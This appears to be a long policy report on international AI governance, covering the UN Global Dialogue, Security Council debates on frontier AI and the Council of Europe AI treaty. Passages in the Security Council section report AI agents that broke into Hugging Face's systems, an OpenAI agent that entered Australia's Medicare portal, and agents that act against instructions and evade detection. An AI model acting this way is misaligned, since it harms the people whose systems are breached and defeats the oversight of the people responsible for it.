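### After the New York session of 2027

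The second Dialogue is to meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, unlike López and Tammsaar, must hold consultations among governments to agree on common understandings about the priorities for international AI governance. The result goes to the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. These understandings are the closest the resolution comes to a negotiated outcome, but it does not specify what form they should take or what happens if governments cannot agree.

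The resolution places the review in the Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, so the co-chairs should have at least the summer for their consultations. Tanner and colleagues instead describe the review as coinciding with the May session.

The future of the panel and the Dialogue is uncertain. The resolution provides for an annual Dialogue but names a place only for 2026 and 2027, and it says the Assembly "may" decide at the review whether to continue both bodies' terms of reference. Participants in a policy forum that Tanner and colleagues summarize took this to mean that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting. A government that wanted to keep the Dialogue could point to the word "annually" and argue that it continues until the Assembly ends it. The panel's members have terms until 11 February 2029, but the review also covers the panel, so the Assembly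 could rewrite its mandate before then.

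## Frontier AI in the UN Security Council

Unlike the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, the Security Council can make legally binding decisions. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, every UN member agrees to carry out the Council's decisions, so the Council could in principle order all 193 member governments to control the AI developers on their territory. It has not done so. The Council held four formal meetings on AI between July 2023 and September 2026, and no resolution or agreed statement appears in accounts of them.

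### How AI gets onto the agenda

Five of the Council's fifteen members are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. The presidency passes to a different member each month, and the president approves the provisional agenda of each meeting. Many presidents use their month to promote a favorite subject through a "signature event". South Korea chose AI for September 2025, according to *Overview* (2025) by Security Council Report, a New York nonprofit that follows the Council. South Korea scheduled the debate for the days when world leaders were in New York.

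The president usually circulates a concept note on why the subject matters and what speakers might address. The members then adopt the agenda, nearly always without a vote. If a member objects, the question is procedural, so nine votes are enough to adopt the agenda and no member has a veto. In December 2014 China and Russia voted against discussing human rights in North Korea, but eleven members voted in favor and the discussion went ahead. Neither the United States nor Russia could have kept AI off the agenda alone. South Korea made objections less likely by using a very broad standing item, "maintenance of international peace and security". The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript, shows the president declaring the agenda adopted as soon as he had read it out.

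Two of the Council's rules of procedure let outsiders speak but not vote. Rule 37 implements the Charter's provision for UN members that have no Council seat but are specially affected by the matter under discussion. Rule 39 covers UN officials and anyone else the Council considers competent to give it information, which is how a company executive can speak there.

The format of a meeting also affects who can speak. Non-members can speak in an open debate, as the leaders of Poland, Fiji and the Netherlands did in 2025. In a briefing, by the Council's own practice, only members make statements after the invited experts. France chose a briefing in September 2026. The head of OpenAI could therefore speak, but the Australian government, whose Medicare portal OpenAI's agent had entered, could not because Australia had no seat on the Council.

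### Briefings, statements and resolutions

A briefing produces a record of what people said but no decision. The president reads out a presidential statement on behalf of the whole Council. All fifteen members must agree on its wording, so an elected member can block it as easily as a permanent one. Lawyers generally regard these statements as non-binding. A resolution on a matter of substance needs nine votes and no veto, and even then it binds governments only where the Council decides something rather than urges or recommends it.

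Even non-binding texts can be hard to agree on. In September 2026, twelve days before France's meeting, members were preparing their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) describes the talks as reportedly tense, partly because of new language about technology. The closest the Council had come to a text on AI was an October 2024 presidential statement on scientific developments in general.

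Security Council members that cannot get the Council to agree on a text can publish their own. According to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI with France, Denmark and Greece on 31 December 2025, just before it left the Council. The statement represents only those four governments.

### The four meetings compared

| Date | Convener and chair | Briefers | Framing |
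|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom; Foreign Secretary James Cleverly | António Guterres; Jack Clark (Anthropic); Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences) | Opportunities and risks for peace and security |
| 19 December 2024 | United States; Secretary of State Antony Blinken | Guterres; Yann LeCun (Meta); Fei-Fei Li (Stanford) | Implications of AI for peace and security |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea; President Lee Jae Myung | Guterres; Yoshua Bengio; Yejin Choi (Stanford) | Benefits, misuse and military applications; the Council's own role |
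| 23 September 2026 | France; Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot | Bengio; Sam Altman (OpenAI); Dario Amodei (Anthropic); Clément Delangue (Hugging Face) | Safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control |

At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. The United States convened the second meeting, but at the third, under a new US president, it denounced global governance of AI.

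Much of the 2025 debate was about war. Guterres asked for a legally binding ban, by 2026, on autonomous weapons that operate without human control. The debate also covered many other concerns, including Bengio's warning that scientists did not know how to build AI that reliably follows instructions. Members disagreed about whether the Council should be discussing AI. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes one group that wanted the Council to anticipate technological threats and another that preferred to discuss AI in the General Assembly and specialized forums.

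Council members have also discussed AI in "Arria-formula" meetings, which are informal, can be hosted by any member, and produce no official Council decision. Albania and the United Arab Emirates hosted one on disinformation in December 2023, and Greece, France and South Korea hosted another on trustworthy AI in April 2025.

### France's argument and the four briefers

France had to show that frontier AI was a security matter and not simply an industrial one. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI makes dual-use expertise (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses) easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. For example, someone who once needed years of training to make a pathogen more dangerous might now get much of the necessary help from a model. The Council has dealt with chemical and biological weapons for decades, so on this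 argument France was extending a subject already before it.

An anonymous European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* made a more speculative case, saying the key question is whether algorithms interacting with each other could one day "trigger a war". That risk is the Council's business, but it applies more to military systems than to the commercial models whose makers France had invited.

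Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, report that Barrot urged governments to write rules together within the UN framework and to establish a global mechanism for governing AI. He also compared the moment to the start of the atomic age. That comparison offers limited support for a Council role, because governments gave the inspection of civilian nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has its own treaty and technical staff. The Council becomes involved mainly when the agency reports a violation.

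Bengio told the Council that no country could contain the danger alone. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared mechanism for reporting them.

Altman asked for much the same, along with common standards for measuring what models can do and secure channels for sharing newly found vulnerabilities. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them aligned, monitored and safe. He also said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". The same day, Australians learned that his company had been slow to report the Medicare intrusion.

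Amodei spoke most directly about which forum should address frontier AI. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»* reports his view that loss of control over AI was serious enough for the Council and should not be left to ministries of economy or telecommunications. He called for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems that would let states evaluate frontier models and verify compliance. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he also called for serious safety incidents to be reported internationally.

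Such a ban would partly repeat the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which already forbids its parties to develop biological weapons by any means. It would add to existing law only if it placed a duty on developers, for instance to test whether a model gives dangerous help and to block that help if it does. As described in press accounts, neither executive's proposals require a binding Council decision, since governments could adopt all of them by treaty or through standards bodies.

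The July attack on Hugging Face was the main evidence before the Council. Bengio spoke of agents from leading companies that act against instructions and try to evade detection. Delangue, whose company was attacked, said, "We were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI," according to Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council on Risks* (2026). He thought the greater danger was unequal access to powerful AI, between attackers and defenders and between strong states and the rest. His company's business depends on open models, so this conclusion serves its interests, though it may still be right.

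The attack has an obvious weakness as an argument for Council action. One American company's agents broke into another's systems. The United States had jurisdiction over both companies, and no government had attacked or threatened another. The incident shows that agents can mount an attack nobody ordered, which is alarming, but the Council would have to infer the danger to peace between states from what such agents might do next.

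### The United States, China and Russia

Michael Kratsios of the White House spoke for the United States in 2025. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’* quotes him as saying, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". In the same speech, he listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that he said endangered progress. He repeated the rejection in India in February 2026, the same month the United States voted against the UN panel's members.

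In his September 2026 speech, he kept that position but said more about safety at home. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he described government work with frontier developers on testing new models, clearinghouses for fixing software weaknesses, and guidance on how existing criminal law applies. He said none of this was a reason to pause development. "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," he told the Council, adding that other governments should do the same for their own people.

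This is a coherent defense of national jurisdiction, which a government has good reason to prefer if it distrusts the Council's other permanent members. But national jurisdiction offers little to an affected state such as Australia, which cannot enforce its laws in California. The United States was still willing to talk about incidents with China, since the two were discussing a notification channel that same week.

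Fu Cong, China's ambassador, supported stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, including against terrorists who misuse AI. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with a larger voice for developing countries, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He also promoted the new AI organization China had founded in Shanghai. He spent much of the speech attacking exclusive "small circles" in technology. Etnet's *中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重* (2026) reports that he linked these circles to attempts by certain powers to monopolize their advantage.

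China's position is closer to France's than America's is, but Fu's support for the UN does not mean he supports binding Council rules. At an open debate in November on conflict and technological change, he warned against stretching the concept of national security too far, according to El Balad's *الصين*. He was probably criticizing American restrictions on technology exports, but the same reasoning could count against a broad reading of the Council's powers.

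Russia objected to the Council as a venue. In 2025 its deputy ambassador Dmitry Polyansky called the discussion premature, although TASS's *Гонка ИИ может нести экзистенциальный риск для человечества* also has him warning that an AI race between rivals could carry an existential risk, as an arms race does. In 2026 another deputy, Alexander Repkin, said that Western states were over-represented on the Council and might impose a self-interested approach on everyone else. He also criticized France's concept note for treating AI purely as a source of risk. RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026) gives his alternative:

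- AI-assisted cyberattacks should go to the Global Mechanism, the UN's new standing forum on information security.
- Military AI should stay with the group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Early in September that group had agreed on a report with a working definition of such weapons and measures for keeping them under human control.

Repkin's complaint about representation has some merit, because Africa and Latin America have no permanent seat. But only six of the fifteen members in 2026 were Western (Denmark, France, Greece, Latvia, the United Kingdom and the United States), three short of the nine votes needed to pass anything. Of his two forums, one deals mainly with how states behave in cyberspace and the other with weapons, and neither is about a company losing control of its own model. Both work by consensus, so Russia could block a text in either one too.

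In November 2026 Russia submitted its own resolution to the Second Committee of the General Assembly, where it has no veto. The committee handles economic and development questions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua were co-authors. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports a vote of 79 to 57 in favour, with 42 abstentions, and says the full Assembly was to consider the text in December. The resolution excludes military uses, calls for wider access for developing countries and opposes a monopoly on AI by a few companies and states. According to Russia, Western governments objected most to the passages on sharing technology and supporting development.

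### Britain and the elected members

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, accepted the executives' warning that governments could not leave safety to the companies. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists his priorities as rigorous testing of frontier models, government access to information about what companies are doing, and stronger defenses for when testing fails. Although Britain is a permanent member of the Security Council, he planned to pursue common international principles through the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027.

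All ten elected members had spoken in the 2025 debate, and five of them (Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia) still had seats a year later. Kyriakos Mitsotakis, the Greek prime minister, urged the Council to govern AI as it had dealt with nuclear weapons and peacekeeping. Panama wanted an international regulatory framework that would also guarantee equal access. Pakistan's defense minister worried that AI makes it easier to resort to force and leaves less time for diplomacy. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", and Algeria's foreign minister said Africa refused to be a "lab rat". A resolution that dealt only with frontier safety would address some of these concerns but not others, especially those of the African members.

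### Authority under Article 39

The Council can use its strongest powers, those in Chapter VII of the Charter, only after it determines under Article 39 that a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression" exists. It can then recommend action, impose measures short of force such as sanctions, or authorize force. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 1995 that the Council has wide discretion to decide what counts as one, though it must stay within the UN's purposes and principles.

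The Council has used that discretion broadly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it treated every act of international terrorism as a threat to peace. In 2004 it did the same for the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, even though the outbreak involved no attack. It did not invoke Chapter VII or impose binding duties in response to the outbreak.

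France's biological and chemical argument fits the 2004 precedent well. The Council could find that frontier models make it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons it already regards as a threat. The cyber argument has weaker support in precedent, because the Council appears never to have made an Article 39 determination about a cyberattack alone.

Loss of control is even harder to classify as a threat to the peace. A lawyer could combine the Ebola resolution, which suggests that a threat needs no culprit, with the proliferation resolution, which suggests that the harm can lie in the future. But Ebola had killed more than 2,500 people by the time the Council acted, and the weapons in the 2004 resolution had a long record of destruction. The Hugging Face attack and the Medicare intrusion are a weak basis by comparison. The Council could probably make the determination lawfully, but it would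 have to rely on forecasts more than many governments would accept.

Russia has already stated one ground for resisting. Its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, told another Council debate that technology threatens peace only in the wrong hands, according to Mosregtoday's *Небензя*. That view would allow action against terrorists who use AI, but not against a system that acts without anyone's direction.

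The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* concludes that the Council's thinking on AI and Article 39 is underdeveloped. The Council was built to deal with identifiable actors and conduct it can attribute to them, and its permanent members lack the consensus needed to create a special AI body. The study recommends regular briefings and better use of existing expert groups. It also argues that repeated Council debates help form customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise when states follow a practice because they consider it legally required. That may be true of human control over weapons, which many governments endorse. Repeated American objections to international oversight of frontier models make a customary rule on such oversight much less likely to form, and would help Washington argue that it was not bound by one.

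### Resolution 1540 as a model

Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously under Chapter VII in April 2004, shows what binding action on AI might look like. Most Chapter VII resolutions respond to a particular conflict or country. This one imposed permanent duties on every state, because the Council feared that terrorists and black-market traders would exploit countries with weak laws. Each government must do three things:

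- give no support to non-state actors who try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- pass and enforce laws that prohibit such attempts;
- keep account of sensitive materials, guard them, and control their export.

A similar resolution on AI could require each government to make its developers test models for dangerous biological knowledge, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. This would partly solve the jurisdiction problem in the Medicare case, because the home state would owe everyone else a duty to use its power over its developers.

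Resolution 1540 may already cover some AI. Its controls extend to "related materials", which include technology that could help to design or produce nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, if that technology is covered by a multilateral agreement or a national control list. A government that put certain model files on its control list could argue that the resolution's existing duties applied to them.

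The resolution has a modest enforcement record. A committee of Council members reviews national reports and matches countries that need help with those that offer it, though the resolution sets no automatic penalty for failing to comply. Nearly all states have reported at least once, but the quality of their laws varies widely.

### The objections to Council law-making

The veto is the most immediate obstacle. In December 2021, Russia vetoed a draft by Ireland and Niger that treated climate change as a factor in conflict, although twelve of the fifteen members supported it. The United States could do the same to a resolution on frontier AI. Even if one passed, the United States and China could each veto any later measure to enforce it against themselves, so the rules would be hardest to enforce against the two leading home states, even though they would be written mainly with those states'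 companies in mind.

The Council's composition makes this worse. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* points out that the permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945. No election can remove the five permanent members, and together they can agree on duties for the other 188 member states. Resolution 1540 invited this complaint because its duties were aimed at non-state actors and did not restrict the permanent members' own nuclear arsenals.

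Resolution 1540 also raised a problem of consent. A state normally takes on a treaty's duties by choosing to join it, but the resolution bound governments that had stayed outside the relevant treaties. India and Pakistan questioned the Council's right to legislate for the world, though Pakistan, then an elected member, voted for the text. Supporters replied that a treaty would take years, that the danger was urgent, and that the Council had heard from non-members in an open debate before it voted.

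That defense would be weaker for AI. Resolution 1540 built on widely accepted treaties against chemical and biological weapons, so most governments already shared the principles it required them to enforce. No comparable treaty sets out how safe a frontier model must be. The exception is the use of AI to make biological weapons, where the principle is old and the United States has shown some interest. Donald Trump told the General Assembly in 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention using AI. Around the end of 2027, the 1540 committee is due to review how states are carrying out the resolution. A government that wanted the Council to address AI could raise the matter in that review without asking for new powers.

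## The Council of Europe treaty and other regional instruments

Unlike Resolution 1540, a treaty binds only the governments that join it. The first binding international treaty on AI is a framework convention that links AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe opened it for signature in September 2024. As of late October 2026, it had not entered into force, because only the European Union had ratified it.

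The Council of Europe is a human rights organization in Strasbourg with 46 member states. It is separate from the EU, although all 27 EU states belong to it. Countries outside Europe have joined some of its treaties. The United States, Japan and Ghana, for example, are parties to its 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime.

### Who negotiated the text

The Council's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, gave the work in 2022 to a Committee on Artificial Intelligence, where all 46 members had a vote. The ministers also admitted the EU and "interested non-European States sharing the values and aims of the Council of Europe" (Explanatory Report to the treaty, Council of Europe, 2024). Eleven such states took part: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. China, India, Russia and all African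 and Southeast Asian governments were absent. The talks therefore resembled a *club*, a group that chooses its members by shared values, capability or alliance.

The eleven non-member states attended as observers and could not vote. The United States and the European Commission nevertheless dominated the negotiations, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), an interview-based study for the Global Public Policy Institute. The Commission also had no vote, but it spoke for EU governments that held 27 of the 46 votes.

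The United States had leverage because other governments wanted its signature. Germany, France, Spain and at least five other EU governments thought wide participation mattered more than strict rules. A weaker treaty posed less risk to them because the EU's own AI Act would bind companies in their market whatever the treaty required. When the United States said it could not sign a particular text, its objection was therefore close to a veto.

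The Commission also slowed the talks until EU governments gave it a negotiating mandate in November 2022, because it did not want to accept treaty language that might conflict with the unfinished AI Act. Serious negotiation began in the spring of 2023 and ended in March 2024. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024.

The committee kept its drafting sessions confidential, and its public records do not show what individual governments wanted. Most of what outsiders know about national positions comes from anonymous interviews, such as Hoxtell's, and from leaks to the press. These accounts are consistent about the main disputes, but nobody can check them against a transcript.

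### Civil society and the drafting group

Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry had observer status. They could attend plenary meetings and comment on drafts, but governments excluded them from the smaller drafting group. Critics have blamed American involvement for this, while Hoxtell attributes the proposal to exclude observers to governments generally.

Officials said that a states-only group would work faster and that governments would speak more candidly in it, after earlier leaks of their positions. Hoxtell objects that the exclusion went against the committee's terms of reference, which called for meaningful participation by civil society. The group's papers were also confidential, so observers could not consult the organizations they represented about them. When the committee did send out drafts, it left little time for comments, and some groups repeated theirs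 aloud in plenary to make sure they were noted. Observer status was also hard to get, because the Council admitted a new organization only if every member state agreed.

The officials Hoxtell interviewed said that civil society groups had still changed the text. The groups' clearest success was Article 16, which requires parties to assess the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But they lost the two arguments they cared about most, over private companies and national security.

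Governments also excluded companies from the closed meetings, but companies had less reason to object because, unlike the other excluded group, they didn't need to be present to get a treaty they could accept. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among the participants, and business representatives realized early that the treaty would place no direct duties on companies. Their attendance dropped sharply after the committee released a new draft in July 2023.

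### What parties would have to do

Governments that join the Council of Europe's AI treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) agree to apply their existing human rights obligations to AI. The treaty creates no new human rights. It sets out broad principles, including human dignity, transparency, accountability, privacy and reliability, and leaves each party to put them into its own law. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to get information about it and challenge its decisions. Each party must set up an independent body to oversee compliance, and must report on its own work within two years of joining.

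The reports go to a Conference of the Parties, which can propose amendments and recommend how to interpret the treaty but cannot fine anyone. If two parties disagree about what the treaty means, they settle the dispute by negotiation or another peaceful method they choose.

The treaty has no separate rules for frontier models, but its definition of an AI system, which the drafters took from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is broad enough to include them along with much simpler software. A frontier developer's duties would depend on the treaty's *scope clause*, which sets out the actors and activities the treaty covers or exempts.

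### The scope clause

Article 3 concerns every activity in the "lifecycle" of an AI system, from design to retirement, that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It treats these activities differently depending on who carries them out and for what purpose.

The treaty's strictest rule covers public authorities. Each party must apply the treaty to AI activities by its public bodies at every level and by private actors working on their behalf, such as a company that runs a benefits system under a government contract.

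For all other private activity, each party must "address" the risks, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it may change the declaration later. A party that did nothing about private AI would be in breach, so Hoxtell goes too far in sometimes describing this as an exclusion of the private sector. The provision is weak because it requires so little. According to the Explanatory Report, administrative and voluntary measures can be enough, and new legislation is not always necessary. A government might comply by relying on companies' safety pledges, if the pledges dealt with the risks.

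Research and development fall outside the treaty while a system is "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. But the drafters intended that released systems should in principle comply with the treaty "including in regard to their design and development", so a party might have to examine decisions a developer made during training.

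A party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, whether an agency or a contractor carries them out, but those activities must still respect international law and the country's democratic institutions. The treaty does cover ordinary police work, as long as national security is not at stake, and dual-use systems, to the extent that their intended purposes are unrelated to national security.

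The treaty does not cover "matters relating to national defence", though a government may choose to apply the rules to its intelligence services.

The table applies these rules to a frontier developer whose home state is a party.

| Activity | Rule that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model inside the company | Research | Exempt until release |
| Testing an agent on the live internet | Limit on the research exemption | Covered if the test could interfere with rights; the state chooses how to address the risk |
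| Selling the model to the public | Private actors | Covered; the state chooses how to address the risk |
| Supplying it to a welfare agency | Public authorities | The treaty applies in full to the agency's use |
| Supplying it to an intelligence service | National security | The state may leave this use out |
| Supplying it to the armed forces | National defence | Outside the treaty |

The exemption for training matters a good deal for frontier AI, because a model can acquire dangerous abilities before anyone outside the company has used it. The treaty would not oblige the company's home state to examine a training run conducted entirely inside a secure laboratory. The state might have to examine the model's development after release, but by then it would be too late to apply the findings to that model.

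OpenAI's Medicare agent is a harder case. It was internal, so the research exemption might apply. But a test that reaches a government health server could plausibly interfere with people's privacy, and the potential to interfere is enough to rule out the exemption, even without proof that the agent saw patient records. One could also argue that a company has made an agent "available for use" once its own staff put it to work, in which case the exemption would not apply.

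If the United States and Australia had both been parties, the United States would have had to address the risks of such tests, though it could have chosen how. Article 25 would also have required the two governments to exchange information, "as appropriate", about significant risks from AI, including those that arise in research. This provision is the closest the treaty comes to incident reporting, but it sets no deadline and helps only if one of the governments knows about the incident. Australia took part in the negotiations and may sign at any time, but it has not done so.

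Selling a model to a military does not exempt the civilian version from the treaty. Routine uses by defence ministries are harder to classify. If a ministry used a chatbot to process its payroll, a lawyer could argue either way about whether this was a matter relating to national defence. The Explanatory Report gives guidance on dual-use systems in its discussion of national security, but offers no equivalent for defence.

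### Which states wanted the exemptions

The United States is largely responsible for the choice on private companies. Drafts published in June 2022 and February 2023 covered both public and private actors, but the July 2023 draft no longer regulated private actors directly. American negotiators said they could accept binding rules only for governments and their contractors. Congress had not decided how to regulate AI companies, and President Biden could do little about them by executive order. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position.

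The EU wanted the reverse arrangement, in which the treaty would cover companies unless a party exempted them. This would have forced the United States to announce that its companies were exempt from a human rights treaty. The United States got its way on default coverage, but the Commission secured a requirement that each party declare what it will do about companies. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil society group, warned that leaving companies out "would send a dangerous signal".

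The two sides switched roles over national security. According to Hoxtell, the United States wanted the treaty to cover it, and EU governments refused. Those governments had just insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act, arguing that the EU's founding treaties leave it to each member state. The Commission therefore had no mandate to include it, and the Americans eventually gave way. Civil society groups secured the sentence requiring exempt activities to respect international law, though.

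The United States argued that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, could not join a treaty that restricted their security services. That makes some sense if the aim was to set a standard for democracies, but it was less necessary to keep China out. Under Article 31, a state that took no part in the negotiations can join only after the treaty enters into force, by invitation, and with the consent of every party. In practice, each party can therefore veto newcomers, although Hoxtell describes the treaty as open to any state.

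No account attributes the research exemption to any one government. Officials generally worried that prescriptive rules would stifle innovation, while civil society groups wanted obligations to start at the design stage.

The Council of Europe's founding statute excludes national defence from the organization's work, and the treaty's drafters borrowed that wording, so the defence exemption needed no sponsor. The drafters could have argued about how to define defence, but governments that wanted rules for military AI had little chance of getting them from this organization.

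*What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, argues that the exemptions suggest UN talks may never produce a binding AI treaty. It compares this problem to the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The Council of Europe avoided that result in 2024 by offering the United States terms it could sign, but the result may be the same if the United States never ratifies.

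### The EU as a party

The EU signed the treaty in its own name on 5 September 2024. The European Parliament later approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced.

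Article 30 expressly allows the EU to sign this treaty as an organization. Under its own law, the EU may do so only where it has *competence*, meaning powers that member states have transferred to it. Where a treaty could affect common EU rules, the EU alone may conclude it. The AI Act contains many such rules on much the same subject, which probably explains why none of the 27 member states has signed separately.

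Member states such as France and Germany are therefore not parties, and the EU's ratification counts once rather than 27 times. The treaty will still bind them, because EU law requires member states to comply with agreements the EU concludes. Once the treaty takes effect, a French ministry will have to follow it in areas of EU competence, and if it does not, the Commission can take France to the EU's court. Each government remains responsible for its own national security.

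In its declaration on private companies, the EU promised to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the Union, through the AI Act and supporting EU law. Ratification therefore adds little to a frontier developer's existing obligations in the EU. EU states that join the treaty must apply EU rules in their dealings with each other on matters the treaty covers, as long as this does not undermine the treaty's purpose.

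The EU gains a place in the Conference of the Parties, where it can press other governments to move closer to its own approach. The treaty does not specify how many votes the EU would have. The Conference must settle its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force, which gives the earliest parties considerable influence over them.

### Five ratifications

Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force. It takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait from that point. If the fifth ratification came on 15 January 2027, for example, the treaty would take effect on 1 May.

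In September 2026, the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) counted 21 signatures and named the EU as the first party. The most recent signature was Albania's, on 15 June. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, showed the same totals in late October. They break down as follows:

- Fifteen members of the Council of Europe outside the EU have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.
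- Five states outside Europe have signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.
- The EU has signed and ratified.

The EU's ratification counts toward the five the treaty needs to enter into force, but not toward the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member. Four more ratifications are needed, at least three of them from member states. As long as the EU's 27 countries leave ratification to the EU, those three must come from the Council's other 19 members. Ratification by all five non-European signatories would therefore not be enough to bring the treaty into force.

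Some published claims make the treaty look further along than it is. A Council of Europe leaflet includes "all G7 members" among the signatories, which is true only if the EU's signature counts for France, Germany and Italy. Several websites wrongly report that the treaty entered into force in 2025. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), in an update from August 2025, gives the date as 1 November and lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified the treaty. The United Kingdom and Norway have signed but not ratified it, and France has not signed in its own name.

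Domestic procedure accounts for part of the delay. After North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice ministry still had to compare the treaty with national law, according to the news site Meta.mk. Switzerland is preparing legislation before it ratifies. The AI treaty is not yet unusually late compared with the Budapest Convention, which also needed five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, and took about two years and seven months to enter into force.

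The lawyer Mujib Jimoh offers a more political explanation, as reported in Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on the stalled treaty. He calls the treaty "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but so far useful mainly as a signal. A government can gain a reputation for supporting rights-based AI rules just by signing. If it also helps bring the treaty into force, it helps start a Conference that will monitor how it implements those rules and may develop shared expectations over time. Some governments may well prefer to stop at the signature, although the ordinary pace of parliaments could also explain the delay.

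### The American signature

The United States signed on the opening day, under President Biden. The Dutch government's Treaty Database still lists that signature, with no ratification or renunciation. The United States has not declared how it would deal with private companies, and does not have to until it ratifies. Only the EU, Norway and Ukraine have ratified. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures".

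Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose before it ratifies. The duty ends if the signatory makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, but it accepts much of it as customary law. It has given such notice before, in letters about the International Criminal Court in 2002 and the Arms Trade Treaty in 2019.

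Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely that the United States will ratify under Donald Trump, whose officials oppose international control of AI. If so, the other parties will have accepted weaker rules on private companies partly to bring in a government that then did not join. The concession still had some benefit, since Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom wanted the same flexibility and also signed. But those three have not ratified either, and each has fewer frontier developers than the United States.

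### The African Union strategy and the ASEAN guide

Africa and Southeast Asia have also adopted common documents on AI, but these are soft law, not treaties.

The African Union's foreign ministers endorsed its Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. The strategy covers 2025 to 2030 and encourages the union's 55 members to write national AI strategies, invest in computing power, data and skills, and adopt safeguards that suit African conditions. It addresses the risks of AI but focuses mainly on economic and social development. Because it is meant for countries that mostly import advanced systems, it is more useful to a ministry buying a model than to one trying to supervise a model's developer.

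A strategy was also quicker than a treaty. The African Union's convention on cybersecurity and data protection, adopted in Malabo in 2014, entered into force only in 2023, when it reached 15 ratifications.

The strategy gives African diplomats an agreed list of requests on capacity, data and participation for wider negotiations. African states have 54 of the 193 votes in the General Assembly, and the African Union has had its own seat in the G20 since 2023, so a common position can have significant influence in both. Governments can still disagree about regulation, as Nigeria and South Africa did in their speeches at the UN in 2026.

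The Council of Europe has tried to interest African governments in its treaty. Hoxtell reports that Hanne Juncher, a senior Council official, discussed it with the African Union in Cairo in November 2024, and that Ghana and Cameroon later expressed interest in becoming observers. As observers, they could follow the work that comes after the treaty, but to become parties they would need an invitation and would have to accept a text that no African government had helped to write.

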